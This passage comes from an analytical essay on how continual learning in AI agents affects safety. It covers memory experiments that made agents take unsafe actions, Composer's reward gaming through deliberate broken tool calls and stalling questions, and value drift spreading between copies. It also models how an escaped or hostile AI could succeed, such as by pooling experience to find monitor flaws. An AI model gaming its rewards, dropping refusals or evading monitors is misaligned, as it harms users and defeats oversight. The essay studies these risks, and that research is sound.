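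Longer prompts can confuse a model regardless of their content. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful browser tasks at first, 51% with the growing memory and 38% with the extra instructions, so almost all of the increase came from the content of the memories. Retrieving more memories at once also made agents less safe.

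The researchers then examined cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most of them, the agent had followed a remembered routine, such as opening a container and putting an object inside, when it should have refused. A memory full of completed tasks contains few examples of when to stop.

In other cases, the memory had corrected the format of the agent's output, which let it complete a harmful task it would otherwise have failed. This explained 39% of the cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the household. These agents had become slightly more capable but not necessarily more willing to do harm, so the household results somewhat overstate the change in their tendencies.

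Over a run of more than 800 steps, the share of the harmful web tasks that Qwen3-32B carried out rose from about 52% to just over 55%. The increase was only about 20 tasks out of 657, but the rate never returned to its starting level.

Memories of refusing harmful tasks prevented much of the decline in safety. They also made the agents worse at harmless tasks, because the agents began to refuse some of those too, so a developer can't solve the problem just by filling the memory with refusals.

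These effects were much smaller than the largest ones in *The Memory Trap*, probably because a note that the user never wants to confirm anything works almost like an instruction, whereas a remembered routine only makes one course of action easier. The requests were also often obviously harmful, while the payment task looked like ordinary work.

### Changes to the weights, and a model that resisted

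Skill acquisition can have similar side effects. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested models that had trained on tasks they generated themselves. Every model became less safe, and safety fell gradually over a 200-step training run. An agent trained to use computers stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites. In another test, a coding agent with fixed weights refused 99.4% of harmful requests before it built up a memory and 54.4% afterwards.

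Memory does not change every model's behaviour. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test of 11 models on 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The agents had records of past actions and feedback that favoured shortcuts, such as offering unauthorised refunds. In customer service, these records raised GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses from 0% to 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate stayed at 0% in all four fields.

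Yet the same Claude model became less safe in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues. The model may resist memories that reward an obvious shortcut but not ones that contain useful routines. The difference could also come from the test, which was small and used the version of the model that reasons at length before answering.

A warning in the prompt helped only sometimes. It eliminated GPT-5.2's unsafe responses in sales but left its rate in customer service at 100%.

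### Three routes to different values

An agent can skip a check without any change in its values. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in Subramani and Arike's series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, describes three ways learning might change the values themselves.

The first is training on whatever the job rewards. Before release, a developer can choose training tasks that don't encourage bad behaviour, but nobody selects the tasks an AI learns from at work in this way. People whose pay depends on sales often become better at manipulating customers, and an AI that updates its weights after every successful sale might do the same.

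This route requires skill acquisition, because the learning that improves the agent's work also alters its values. The experiments only partly support this route. The self-training results show that weight updates can reduce refusals, but those models weren't working for a badly designed reward. The refund cases had such a reward, but only the agent's memory changed.

In the second route, an agent reflects and keeps its conclusions. An agent told to be helpful, honest and harmless will sometimes find that these goals conflict, and it may decide that one comes first. If it has a notes file, it can save this conclusion and build on it the next day.

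The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls it value systematization when an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. For example, a person with ordinary moral views might become a utilitarian, who cares above all about total welfare. That person might then care more about animals, or become willing to do terrible things for the greater good.

Other researchers doubt that agents will question their most basic goals. Subramani and Arike reply that a capable agent has to ask whether its subgoals are worth pursuing, and that it could come to question its basic goals in the same way. This would require durable memory unless the agent's conclusions are stored in its weights. None of the experiments directly tests whether this happens. The agents in *The Memory Trap* did turn single remarks into broad rules, but these rules were about what a user wanted, not what the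 agent valued.

The third route is spread between copies, which requires shared memory or weight updates. Alex Mallen, another AI safety researcher, argues that values aimed at long-term influence are especially likely to spread, since they give an agent a reason to pass them on. Some chatbot personas have already spread in a similar way through people, by persuading users to post text online that helps others bring up the same persona.

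The memory experiments indirectly support this route, because a new session of a frozen model is in the same position as another copy that reads the same notes file. If one copy saves an overly broad permission in a shared memory, the others will probably follow it too. A habit would then spread between copies, as methods and a false belief about scoring spread through the Hugging Face message board. It is still unknown whether a goal would spread in the same way, against the model's training and any notes that contradict it.

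The routes could also combine. An agent might pick up a bad habit from its job, turn it into a general goal by reflecting on it, and save that goal where other copies of the agent will read it.

### Why bounded, readable and unshared updates are safer

Under all three routes, the danger depends heavily on the kind of updates the agent makes. If the updates are bounded, the agent can't drift arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested. If they are readable, a person or a monitoring program has a chance to notice a strange new rule before the agent acts on it. If each agent has its own memory, a bad lesson affects one agent rather than thousands.

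In these experiments, a single sentence in a notes file can change an agent's behaviour enormously, so limiting the size of the memory doesn't guarantee a limit on the change in behaviour. Reading the notes doesn't guarantee safety either, because notes that looked narrow still led to unsafe actions. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend reading an agent's notes and also testing how the agent behaves with them.

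Text is still easier to undo than a change to the weights. Without the note, Sonnet 4.6 almost always asked first, so deleting the note should restore that behaviour. (The main drawback of text is that an agent can copy it easily, which is what lets some agents spread as text files.)

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that an agent may later treat a passing interaction as established knowledge, and recommends separate controls on writing, keeping, retrieving and deleting memories. In the payment example, a control on writing could have added to the note that the permission covered one deletion, and a control on retrieval could have kept the note out of a task about payments. Liang and colleagues also suggest that agents ask the user before relying on a remembered preference to do anything irreversible.

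Companies may not always choose the safer kind of update. Subramani and Arike think companies are somewhat unlikely to release agents with unbounded, unreadable updates to the public, especially if readable memory is good enough for most office work. But they expect open-source agents of this kind to appear eventually, and if those were much more capable, companies would be under pressure to match them.

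### Tests that go out of date

A safety test before release measures the system as it is at the time, so the result may not hold once the agent has stored memories. If a developer had run the 200 payment-like scenarios on Sonnet 4.6 without memory, it would have found unsafe actions in fewer than 1% of runs and might reasonably have released the model. After one chore and one note, it would have found unsafe actions in about 80% of runs.

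The example of Sonnet 4.6 suggests that memory is enough to make a test out of date, even when the model's weights are frozen. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a test of a frozen model stays valid until the developer releases a new version, and this problem begins only when the weights change during use. Weight updates would make the problem worse, since testers couldn't set them aside as easily as a notes file.

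Developers could test models with invented memories. Inventing one note is easy, but inventing a record of several months is much harder because each entry depends on earlier ones. Developers could also repeat the tests while the agent is in use, but that is expensive, and an agent that learns from everything it does might learn to recognise the tests.

Other safeguards applied before release also weaken. For example, a developer can leave dangerous documents out of the training data, but an agent that learns during use might later find the same information and keep it.

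Wilf-Townsend (2025) points out in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that rules in the European Union and California identify which models to regulate partly by the computing power used to train them. That figure is a less reliable guide to a model that has gained abilities since its release. Learning could also weaken a developer's safeguards, perhaps by accident, without adding any ability. It would then be harder to decide whether the developer or the user was responsible.

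The Oxford group proposes limiting how far a system may drift before someone has to test it again, and keeping detailed logs of what it has learned. Text memory automatically provides part of such a log, but it doesn't record how the agent will interpret each entry.

### What memory makes easier

Readable memory can also make an agent easier to supervise. A monitor that sees only today's session may not understand why the agent trusts a certain supplier, but it might find the reason in a memory file covering the past three months. An honest agent could explain its decisions better if it remembered making them.

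Developers could also correct faults sooner. Many corrections now have to wait for the next model or a change to the standing instructions, but an agent that can learn could get a specific correction on the day someone notices the fault. The refusal memories in Zhao and colleagues' experiments show that this can work, though they also made the agent less useful.

The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes EchoSafe, a system that uses stored reflections to adapt its safety decisions to the context, but cautions that memory may not have the same effect in text agents. Subramani and Arike also acknowledge that it is unclear whether a method that is good at teaching an agent its job would be equally good at teaching it to behave well.

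### Whether durable memory is enough

Durable memory alone is enough to make many frozen models behave less safely. In the two main experiments, the agents faced no opponents, their weights did not change, and they needed no new abilities except in the formatting cases. The effect of memory depends on the model. Fable 5 rarely took unsafe actions even with its notes, so better training may reduce the problem.

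This risk could cause serious accidents, such as a large payment to the wrong account. It falls well short of a takeover because none of these agents developed a lasting goal of its own or tried to work against people. Memory could preserve such a goal if an agent had one, but the experiments don't show that memory alone would create one.

| Component | Unsafe behaviour in the memory experiments | Training on the job's rewards | Lasting reflection | Spread between copies |
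|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durable memory | Required, and enough for most of the models | Replaced by changes to the weights | Required, unless the conclusions go into the weights | Required in shared form, unless copies share weight updates |
| Persistent knowledge | Not used | Not used | Not used | Not used |
| Skill acquisition | Barely used, apart from better formatting | Required | Not used | Not used |
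| Adaptation to opponents | Not used | Not used | Not used | Not used |
| Experimental support | Good, but from artificial tasks | Partial | None directly | Indirect |

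## Learning that arrives one component at a time

Developers are unlikely to give AI systems all four components of continual learning at once. Notes files came first, and some companies now retrain models every few hours or days on what their users do. If a dangerous scenario needs several components together, the effect of adding one depends on which others the system already has.

### A model that changes every few hours

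Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent that can run on the company's own model, Composer. Developers mostly train coding models on simulated tasks, but the person directing the work is much harder to simulate than the computer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explained in March 2026 how Cursor trains Composer on real users instead:

1. Cursor puts a version of the model into service and collects billions of tokens from its interactions with users.
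2. It turns the users' responses into rewards.
3. It calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and makes the adjustment.
4. It tests the new version to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

The company first used this method on Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives a simplified example of the reward, which is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for making no suggestion. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the average reward for showing it is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which equals *p* − 0.25. Training therefore teaches the model to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.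 The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

The cycles are short because the method uses the model's recent actions to estimate how to adjust the weights, and the estimate is reliable only if the current version took those actions. After each adjustment, Cursor has to deploy the new version to users and collect new data before it can properly calculate the next one. That data was easy to get because Tab handled over 400 million requests a day.

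By Cursor's own figures, the gains for Composer were small. In a test on Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent dissatisfied replies 3.13% less often. Jackson and colleagues don't state how many updates these gains took. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), when Cursor launched Composer 2.5 in May, it credited larger-scale training, harder practice environments and new training methods. Most of what Composer can do probably still comes from training before release.

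Composer also learned some things that Cursor didn't want. Cursor had been throwing away examples in which the model called a software tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, which let it avoid the penalty. Cursor began counting broken calls as failures. Later, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

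Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users complain when their code doesn't work. The argument is good for faults that users notice and dislike, but much weaker for flattery, which users may enjoy, or for harm to people who aren't using the product.

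Composer is on the border between continual learning and developer retraining. Its changes are lasting and come from experience in use, but Cursor chooses the rewards, calculates the updates and decides which versions to release. Each version is frozen while it works.

This loop lets Composer acquire skills in a limited way, but it doesn't give Composer a record of last week's session with a particular user. It also provides little persistent knowledge of any one company's code because it combines lessons from all users, though Cursor is looking into versions for particular organisations. The loop doesn't really adapt to opponents either. The closest example is the repeated correction of rewards, in which training exposed a gap, Cursor closed it, and training exposed another.

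A copy of Composer that escaped from Cursor would lose the whole training loop. Even if it could rent the chips and compute the updates, a single agent wouldn't have nearly enough users to produce billions of tokens of feedback every few hours.

### Other partial arrivals in 2026

Trajectory, a start-up founded by former Google and Apple researchers, sells a similar service to companies that don't have Cursor's training staff. It adapts an open-weight model to a customer's needs and retrains it on problems that come up in use. At Decagon, which makes customer-service agents, it retrains the model on conversations that the AI had to hand over to a person, according to Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026). Infobae notes that success is harder to measure in fields like customer service than in programming.

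MediaPost reports that Trajectory has been retraining its models weekly and hopes to do it hourly or after every interaction. Its customers choose which data to use, and each update has to pass their tests and approval process, according to AI Engineer, which runs conferences for software developers. In UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round*, co-founder Michael Elabd argues that keeping people involved is safer than letting AI systems improve themselves. He has a commercial interest in this claim, but the cases so far support it.

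Trajectory's research could loosen one of Cursor's constraints. Its method can train a model on records from an earlier version, so it doesn't need fresh data after every update. How well this works on long projects is less clear. AI Engineer (2026) summarises a talk in which Trajectory's chief executive, Ronak Malde, described training that diverges when models learn from long tasks with many tool calls. A hostile project lasting months would consist largely of such tasks.

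Another start-up, Engram, is working on persistent knowledge. According to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, it wants to put a team's knowledge into a model's weights so that the model knows the company as well as an employee who has worked there for several years.

Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a method, which Google Research presented in October 2026, that moves a model's knowledge from short-term memory into its weights during periods of "sleep". While awake, the model holds new information in fast, temporary parts of the network. During sleep it takes no input. It copies the information into fresh weights, so that new facts don't overwrite old ones, and then practises on examples it generates itself. When the model learned several unfamiliar languages in a row, it forgot almost nothing of the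 earlier ones. People set the training rules, and Google has not announced a product that uses the method.

None of these systems is designed to learn from people trying to stop it. If development continues in this order, adaptation to opponents may arrive last, or as a side effect of another component.

### Multiplying and averaging

A toy example with invented numbers shows why the order matters. Suppose a hostile plan needs an AI to remember, acquire skills and adapt to opponents. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI rates 0.9 for memory because it has a good notes file, 0.2 for skill acquisition and 0.3 for adaptation. The example leaves out persistent knowledge because records mostly substituted for it in the cases so far.

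If a failure in any one area ruins the plan, and the failures are independent, we can treat each strength as the chance of succeeding in that area. The plan's chance of success is then their product, 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054. The economist Michael Kremer used the same multiplication in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) to describe production in which one badly done task can ruin the rest.

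If strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, an average might be a better model. The table compares the two.

| Change | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.054 | 0.47 |
| Memory raised to 1 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Skill acquisition raised to 0.9 | 0.243 | 0.70 |
| Adaptation raised to 0.9 | 0.162 | 0.67 |
| Skill acquisition and adaptation both raised to 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.90 |

In the product model, the second improvement adds much more to the chance of success than the first. If skill acquisition arrives first, it adds 0.189, and adaptation then adds 0.486. If adaptation arrives first, it adds 0.108, and skill acquisition then adds 0.567. Whichever arrives last looks like the dangerous one, even though skill acquisition multiplies the chance of success by 4.5 and adaptation multiplies it by 3 in either order. In the average model, skill acquisition adds about 0.23 and adaptation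 adds 0.20, whichever arrives first.

Neither model fits every scenario. The averaging model predicts that an AI with a strength of 0.9 in two components and 0 in adaptation would still succeed 60% of the time. That is hard to believe if the AI has to hide from a determined search for six months, but plausible if it only has to steal a file before anyone notices. Real cases can also fall between the two models. Without its files, the 2025 espionage campaign would probably have shrunk to a few targets, whereas the product model predicts complete failure when any component is missing.

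### Long chains and second chances

A similar effect occurs within a single component if the plan has many steps. Suppose a plan has 50 steps and any failure ends it. If an AI's success rate on each step rises from 95% to 99%, its chance of finishing the plan rises from about 8% (0.95⁵⁰) to about 61% (0.99⁵⁰). A test of single steps would show only the rise of four percentage points.

Persistent knowledge could matter more than the first example suggests. An agent that knew a network well might make slightly fewer mistakes at each step. If that raised its success rate per step from 95% to 97%, its chance of completing all 50 steps would rise from about 8% to 22%.

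But these calculations assume that the AI gets only one try at each step. If it can retry each failed step once, and the second try is independent of the first, a 95% success rate per step rises to 1 − 0.05² = 99.75%, and the chance of finishing is about 88%. Raising the success rate of each try to 99% would increase the chance of finishing to about 99.5%. That improvement in skill therefore adds only about 11 percentage points with retries, compared with 53 without them.

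Substitutes also make the jump smaller in the three-component example. Suppose the developer's retraining substitutes for skill acquisition with a strength of 0.7, and human helpers substitute for adaptation with a strength of 0.6. The chance of success starts at 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.378. When the AI later gains both components at a strength of 0.9, its chance almost doubles to 0.729. Without the substitutes, it would have increased more than thirteenfold.

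The smaller jump isn't much comfort, because a good substitute can shrink it only by making the system dangerous before continual learning arrives. The advantage also disappears if the AI loses the substitute. An AI that escaped from its developer would fall from 0.7 to 0.2 on skill acquisition, so a later improvement in its own learning would make a much bigger difference to it than to a copy still at the company.

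### Which component would add the most by itself

In the product model, raising the weakest required component to a given level increases the chance of success the most. The next table gives invented starting points for different kinds of plan. Each of the last three columns shows the chance of success after raising one component to 0.9, unless it is already there.

| Plan | Memory, skill acquisition, adaptation | Start | Memory raised | Skill acquisition raised | Adaptation raised |
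|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long intrusion that nobody notices, by an AI without notes | 0.2, 0.8, not needed | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Escaped AI that has skilled people looking for it | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.162 | 0.648 |
| AI that builds a political following | 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.405 | 0.081 |

In the first two rows, the 0.8 stands for skills that training before release has already supplied, in place of skill acquisition.

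Memory would therefore add the most for an AI with no records at all. Most current agents already have a notes file or something similar, so some of the risk that memory adds is already present, and a better memory would have less effect on what they can do. It could still change what they are willing to do, as the memory experiments showed.

Persistent knowledge seems unlikely to be the component that adds the most by itself. Looking things up worked well enough for the agents in the espionage campaign and at Hugging Face. Knowledge stored in the weights would save such agents time and prevent some mistakes, and it would be harder for people to read than a notes file. Persistent knowledge would matter much more if Byrnes is right that some kinds of understanding can't be held in a context window.

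That leaves skill acquisition and adaptation. In the first example, skill acquisition added more because it started slightly lower, at 0.2 rather than adaptation's 0.3, but both numbers were invented. If skill acquisition had started at 0.4, adaptation would have added more, so we can't tell from the arithmetic which one adds more in general.

A better reason to put skill acquisition first is that it can produce adaptation. The attackers that kept beating KataGo adapted to each repair by training until they had a new attack. Against a defender who keeps closing gaps, adapting mostly means acquiring new skills. If raising skill acquisition to 0.9 in the first example also raised adaptation from 0.3 to 0.6, the chance of success would be 0.486, twice what it would be with adaptation still at 0.3.

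This applies only to strong skill acquisition, which the AI controls and which works with little feedback. It doesn't apply to Composer's loop or to the shallow adaptation that Nesov expects companies to sell. Strong skill acquisition could also take more computing power than an AI in hiding can get, as the contest in Go suggested.

Even strong skill acquisition might add little for an AI that stays with its developer, because retraining already gives it new skills. An escaped AI that is already a good hacker would probably gain more from adaptation than from any other component of continual learning. Frozen models may already have some ability to adapt, as the runs on AISI's hardest network suggested, but nobody has yet tested them for months against defenders who keep fixing security holes.

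### Whether one missing part could release the rest

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a 2026 essay by Knoche, argues that AI capabilities could rise suddenly. Language models already have two kinds of memory that exceed any person's. Their weights hold much of what is on the public internet, and a context window of 128,000 tokens can hold a 300-page book word for word. But nothing moves from the context window into the weights. If researchers connected the two, models that already know a great deal could start to build up skills over long tasks.

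This would be an overhang, meaning that existing systems already have capability that adding one missing part would release at once. In the product model, an overhang exists when every component except one is already strong.

Knoche describes two designs from Google researchers that could provide the connection. Titans adds a small memory network that changes its own weights as the model reads, with the largest changes when the text is surprising. Hope divides much of the network into blocks that update at different speeds, so that information can pass from fast blocks to slow ones. In one test, models learned two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. Models using ordinary in-context learning lost the first language when they started on the second, while those with three speeds of memory kept nearly all of it. Google's sleep method comes from the same line of work.

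The experiments were small. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights and the largest Hope model had 1.3 billion. The researchers also modified an existing model with 8 billion. As Knoche acknowledges, it isn't clear that these techniques will work at the size of the leading models.

A later experiment gives a more direct hint that small changes to a model's weights can sometimes greatly improve its performance. According to The Rio Times, researchers at MIT reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. So small an edit could hardly have taught the model that much mathematics. More likely, the model already had most of the ability and the edit helped it use that ability, perhaps only by changing how it formatted its answers. That would be a modest overhang, and little evidence about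 skills that aren't in the weights at all.

The size of the overhang depends on how well notes already carry information from one session to the next. Knoche thinks notes will fall short, for much the same reasons as Patel (summaries lose details) and Byrnes (in-context learning probably can't create new concepts). But Knoche also considers that notes might be enough, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. If so, much of the overhang has already been released, and putting the same information into the weights would mostly make it more efficient to use.

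One commenter on the essay thought the missing part was data. Models learn from books and documents, which contain few examples of someone failing, getting feedback and doing better. The commenter suspected that Titans might already be capable of crude continual learning without anyone knowing, because nobody had trained it on such examples. If so, a lab with the right data could make progress quickly using a design that already exists. But the commenter expected that data to be expensive to collect, which would give the rest of the industry some time.

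Knoche compares continual learning to the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models in late 2024. Around that time, the length of software tasks that models could complete began doubling every 4 or 5 months, instead of about every 7. This comparison supports faster growth better than a sudden jump. Doubling every 7 months multiplies task length by about 3.3 in a year, and doubling every 4.5 months multiplies it by about 6.3. The difference becomes very large over several years, but people could see it happening.

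### Weak early versions

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel agrees that complete continual learning would be decisive if it "dropped out of nowhere", but he expects it to develop gradually, as in-context learning did. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a model could learn from examples in its prompt, and developers have been improving this ability since. He thinks a lab will probably release something called continual learning in 2026, that it will be real progress, and that human-level learning might take another 5 to 10 years.

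The first part of this forecast has held up fairly well. In 2026 companies were selling models that learn from use, and these were useful but limited. But the clearest examples came from Cursor and Trajectory, while Patel had been thinking of the large labs.

Patel also expects the lead to be temporary. Other companies could work out how a new feature was implemented by using it, then copy it and improve it slightly. Earlier advantages that were supposed to compound, such as having more users to learn from, haven't stopped the leading companies from overtaking each other every month or so. This is a good reason to doubt that one company would gain a lasting lead, but it is less reassuring about risk, because every company that copies the feature adds more systems that have it.

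Kokotajlo also expected continual learning to arrive gradually, but much faster. In his reply to Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that the models in *AI 2027* go from weekly updates to daily retraining, which he described as clumsy, and then to better methods by the middle of 2027. In March 2026, Cursor was already updating Composer more than once a day, with gains of two or three percent, so the frequency of updates is a poor measure of how much a model learns.

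In the same exchange, from June 2025, Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as people by the end of 2028, while Patel gave even odds for 2032. Kokotajlo's reason was that AI would speed up AI research first, so that an innovation people might otherwise reach in 2032 would come within the same year. They therefore disagree less about whether weak versions come first than about how long those versions would last. Ten small improvements spread over seven years would give people plenty of warning. If automated researchers made the same ten improvements in a few months, each step would still be small, but few institutions could respond before the next one.

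### What copies can pool

Patel's strongest argument for a large effect is that AI systems can share what they learn. A surgeon can't merge her experience with a lawyer's. Copies of one model might be able to merge what they learn, so that in effect a single AI learns every job in the economy at once. He thinks such an AI could become superintelligent fairly quickly without further advances in algorithms, and calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". Greenblatt's caveat about the cost of efficient learning applies here too.

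The AI researcher Beren Millidge suggested to Patel how this could work. Specialised agents would do jobs and bring back what they had learned, and a central model would train on all of it in batches. Composer already does a crude version of this by pooling the reactions of Cursor's users and giving everyone the same new model. Trajectory instead adapts its models to each customer separately, so a lesson from Decagon's service calls presumably doesn't reach Trajectory's legal customers.

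Pooling weights would pass on new abilities more directly than the message board at Hugging Face did. An agent there had to find a message, read it and work out how to use it, while an agent with updated weights would start out with the new ability. But a faulty lesson, including any change in values, would reach every copy just as quickly, and people couldn't delete it as they could a message.

Patel thinks the benefits of pooling would diminish. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot from their work, the next thousand would learn less, and the millionth might learn nothing new. How quickly the benefits diminish depends on how rare the important lessons are. If a lesson comes up in one job out of a thousand, a thousand copies doing one job each have about a 63% chance of encountering it, and ten thousand copies are almost certain to. If it comes up in one job out of a million,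 a thousand copies have only a 0.1% chance, and it takes a million copies to reach 63%.

Lessons that rare are probably not worth much in ordinary consulting, but a single one could be very valuable to a hostile project. A flaw in a monitoring system that shows up once in a million sessions is useless to a single agent, but a large population of agents that pooled its experience could find the flaw and then use it everywhere. Defenders could also pool what their own agents learned about attacks, with the advantage of being able to do so openly.

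### Sharp rises in ability, use and risk

People who argue about whether continual learning will arrive suddenly can mean a sharp rise in what the best system can do, in how widely people use such systems, or in the chance of a catastrophe, and these need not happen together.

Ability could rise sharply while cost holds back use. Companies run models cheaply by processing many users' requests together on the same weights. Giving each user different weights would prevent this unless someone found a new technique. Knoche therefore expects the first products to compute updates in advance and share them among many users, as Cursor does. Separate weights would make sense first for large companies, which already pay more than $200,000 a year for a senior engineer.

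Use of AI could also rise sharply after a small gain in ability. If Patel is right that the inability to learn on the job keeps AI out of most office work, a version that was just good enough at it could spread very quickly. He expects companies to find such an AI much easier to hire than a person, because it could read all their messages and documents in minutes and they could copy one that had already proved itself. The AI would then have access to far more systems, and people who had come to depend on it would find it harder to switch off. In the slow takeover scenarios, this access and dependence matter more than a rise in ability.

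Risk could rise sharply even if ability and use both grew steadily. If an AI attempting the earlier 50-step plan starts with a 10% failure rate at each step and halves it every year, its chance of finishing the plan is about 0.5% at first, 8% after one year, 28% after two and 53% after three. Over those three years, its success rate at a single step rises gradually from 90% to just under 99%.

This makes it less likely that Patel's early versions would provide enough warning. In the product model, a system weak in two of the required components almost always fails, so several years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence about what happens when the last component improves. Failed attempts would be more informative, if people noticed them. The Hugging Face intrusion was one such attempt, and its agents were strong in shared memory and hacking but did little to resist the people who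 shut them out.

Frequent updates make it harder to watch for the missing component. At one version every five hours, a model could go through about 430 versions in a quarter. Cursor tests each version before release, but an outside evaluator who visited four times a year would see only a handful of them. The evaluator would learn more by tracking the weakest component, for example by running the same contest against a changing defence on each visit.
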